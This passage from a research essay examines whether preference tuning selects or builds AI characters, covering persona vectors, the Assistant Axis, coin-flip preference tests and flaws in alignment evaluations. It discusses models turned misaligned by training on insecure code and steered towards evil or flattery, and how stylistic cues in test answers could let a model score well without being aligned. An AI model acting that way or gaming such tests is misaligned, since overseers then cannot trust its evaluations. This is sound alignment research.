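After tuning, experimenters can train each model further on data unrelated to character and check whether it returns to its behaviour from before tuning. If tuning only hid the characters learned in pretraining, they might reappear. Tice and colleagues ran this test because earlier work had suggested that models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. They trained their tuned models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where they were at the end of tuning.

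That result is consistent with most accounts, so it does little to distinguish them. If preference tuning selects a character the model already learned, harmless data should leave the odds between characters unchanged, because they carry no evidence about character. The values should also persist if tuning constructs the character, since nothing in the new data would undo it. The models had also seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, so this was a mild disturbance. Minder and colleagues' models did lose some of their values after training on chemistry.

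A more useful version would compare which way the arms drift. Suppose most speakers in one corpus are curt and most in another are flatterers, and tuning makes both assistants patient and frank. If more training on arithmetic then made the first assistant curt and the second a flatterer, that would be good evidence that the pretrained characters had survived tuning. If both drifted the same way, the new data would be the more likely cause.

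Recovery from bad training is easier to observe. OpenAI took the model it had misaligned with insecure code, trained it on 120 examples of secure code, and measured no remaining misalignment. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any task restored good behaviour, whichever task had caused the damage. Such quick recovery suggests that the helpful assistant character was still available. But good examples are evidence of a good character, so these experiments test how easily a model can select the assistant again and don't show what happens when the training data are neutral.

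### Finding a trait in the network's activity

As a network reads or writes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as its activations. To find the direction for a trait, researchers have the model write some text that shows the trait and some that shows its opposite. They average the activations over each set and subtract:

v = average activations for evil text − average activations for harmless text.

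If steering the model along v makes its text more evil, the direction affects behaviour, which a mere correlation would not show.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026) studied evil, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in some situation. A judge model then discarded text that was incoherent or didn't show the trait.

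The very early directions could still steer the finished assistant, but they differed from the final ones. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the earliest usable directions scored about 0.3 against the final ones, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sadism also became more common in the evil text the model wrote. Early directions don't always keep their effect after tuning. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the tuned version.

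The study also extracted evil directions from stories and from conversations. The direction from stories raised the evil score of dialogue by 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, slightly more than the direction from conversations did. A model pretrained without dialogue may therefore still learn villains that it can later play in conversation.

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped whole characters in *The Assistant Axis* by having three tuned models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main way the roles differed. In all three models, this difference ran from bards, ghosts and hermits at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default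 assistant minus the average for the other roles.

To see what the axis represented before tuning, Lu and colleagues used it to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When steered towards the assistant, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists, consultants and other helpers, and less often with a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly or kind. The researchers take this to mean that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during tuning.

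This is among the best evidence from finished models that tuning selects existing characters, but the axis came from tuned models. The experiment shows that the direction already meant something in the base models, not that someone looking only at those models would have singled it out. Lu and colleagues repeated the role mapping on the base version of Gemma and got nearly identical main directions, though they used text written by the tuned version. They also describe the assistant as a blend of many character types, which fits selection of parts from many characters better than selection of a single character.

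In an ablation, the experimenters can't apply a direction found in one arm to another, because networks trained separately from scratch need not use the same coordinates. They can instead compare how the roles line up along each model's main direction. Lu and colleagues found correlations above 0.92 between their models on this measure. If the full-corpus assistant sits nearest to consultants and tutors, the selection hypothesis predicts that an assistant pretrained without advice pages will have different neighbours, perhaps encyclopedists. Small models can't play 275 roles convincingly, so every arm could read the same prepared text while the experimenters record its activations. That measures how a model represents characters when it reads, which may differ from what it does when it writes.

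### Represented, but not preferred

In contrast to these findings, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, September 2026) found almost no preference between harmless and harmful tasks before tuning. It used a test that Marks and colleagues had proposed. A user says that a coin flip will decide whether the assistant gets a harmless task or a harmful one. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the researcher measures the probabilities the model assigns to heads and tails. Each pair of tasks appears in four versions to cancel any bias toward the word "heads" or the task mentioned first.

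Base models mostly gave the two results of the coin flip about equal probability. Tuned models tended to give a higher probability to whichever result led to the harmless task. Tuned Qwen 2.5 14B gave that result a probability of 83%, and tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave it 54%. In the checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared with DPO. It never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, whose DPO pairs compared reasoning quality instead of chat replies.

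| Study | What it measured | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | Whether a trait's direction can steer the model | Present very early | Base-model directions mostly still work |
| Lu and colleagues | The direction from other roles towards the assistant | Promotes helpful humans | Marks the default assistant |
| Nguyen | A preference for harmless tasks | Close to zero | Clear in most larger models |

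These results don't conflict. The first two studies measured what a model can represent, and Nguyen measured what it leans towards when it hasn't been asked to play a particular character. A model can represent a character without leaning towards it. If a base model represents thousands of speakers, some who like harmless tasks and some who don't, there is no reason for it to give one result of a fair coin flip a higher probability than the other.

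A near-zero preference in base models is also poor evidence for construction, because it follows from all three accounts. The difference between the two OLMo pipelines doesn't distinguish between the accounts either. Pairs that compare an assistant's conduct could select a character who prefers harmless tasks or teach that preference from scratch, while pairs about reasoning would do neither.

The preference appeared when the user was speaking, which is a problem for a simple version of selection, because a character who exists only on the assistant's turns shouldn't affect what the user reports about a coin. Nguyen offers two readings. The assistant's character may spread into the model's picture of other speakers, or tuning may give preferences to the predictor itself, so that there is no longer a neutral simulator with a character on top. The results fit both. Narrow bad training also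 shifted the preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on dangerous sports or risky finance reversed it, although the users in that training data had made only ordinary requests.

Planting characters in the pretraining corpus could help show which character tuning selected. Suppose the corpus contains a patient woman who always walks, the tuning data never mention travel, and a coin flip will decide whether the user asks for a walking route or a driving route. If the tuned model assigns walking a probability above one half, the preference must have come from pretraining and spread to its predictions of the user's turn. This effect grows with model size within most model families, so a model with 3 billion parameters may be too small to show it.

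The measurement tools may bias the evidence towards selection. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on a base model, so the autoencoder could represent the effects of tuning only through features the base model already had. A feature created during tuning would appear as a mixture of old features or not at all. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* likewise took directions from base models and tested whether they still worked after tuning, but it did not search the tuned model for new directions that might work better. Features inherited from pretraining may also be easier to recognise, since researchers can look up the web pages that activate them.

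Experimenters should therefore train a second autoencoder on each tuned model. They should also teach every arm something they know to be new during tuning, such as an invented cipher. If their tools don't identify the cipher as new, then failing to find new persona features is very little evidence that none formed.

### Measuring character in a model that writes badly

Small models often drift off topic when they write freely, so researchers often compare the probabilities a model assigns to two fixed answers. This works only if the model can handle the format, so Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to midtraining. Adding such questions to an experimental arm whose training data should contain no questions and answers would put back some of the deleted text.

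Leaving the questions out can make an arm look less aligned than it is, because it guesses when it doesn't understand the format. Suppose an arm chooses the misaligned action on 10% of the questions it understands, but understands only 60% of them and guesses between two options on the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%, compared with 10% for an equally aligned arm that understood every question. To estimate how often each arm guesses, experimenters can also ask it questions with obvious answers in the same format, such as whether to eat soup with a spoon or a hammer.

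Experimenters can instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to two possible endings of a piece of ordinary prose. This puts longer endings at a disadvantage, because each extra token lowers the total probability. If every token has a probability of one half, a ten-token ending has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-token ending about one in a million. The arms may also differ in the probabilities they assign to certain words. A model pretrained without blunt speakers will assign a low probability to a blunt sentence, whoever is talking. Experimenters can correct for both problems by subtracting the log-probability of the same ending after a neutral opening. The difference measures how much more likely the ending is when it comes from the assistant.

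When models write freely, another language model usually grades their answers. Li, Dai and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings of 200 responses and found a correlation of 0.60. Other judge models agreed with theirs about as well as the humans did. Random disagreement averages out over hundreds of answers, but a consistent bias does not. If removing training text makes a model write clumsily, and the judge mistakes clumsy writing for coldness, the arm that lost the most text will seem the least kind.

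Incoherent answers can also make a model look better than it is. Under a common rule, which Tice and colleagues followed in their fine-tuning tests, an answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent. Suppose 20% of the coherent answers in two arms are misaligned, but one arm is coherent 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their scores would be 18% and 12%, and the difference would come entirely from coherence. Mukherjee and colleagues discarded any evaluation in which at least a quarter of the answers were degenerate. Researchers should also report how many answers were coherent and what share of those were misaligned.

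Test questions can end up in the corpus. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents showing the right choice for each of their main questions, so a model could do well by remembering them. Their second set of questions had no matching documents, which avoids that problem. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, and the answers may share a style. In several published examples, the aligned option includes a drawback introduced by "even though", while the misaligned one includes a justification introduced by "since". A model might learn to prefer the first phrasing without learning anything about how AIs should behave.

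An easy check is to show each model the two options without the question. If it still picks the aligned option far more than half the time, the wording reveals the answer. It would be safer still for one group to write the test and seal it before another group, using different sources and a different language model, writes any of the corpus.
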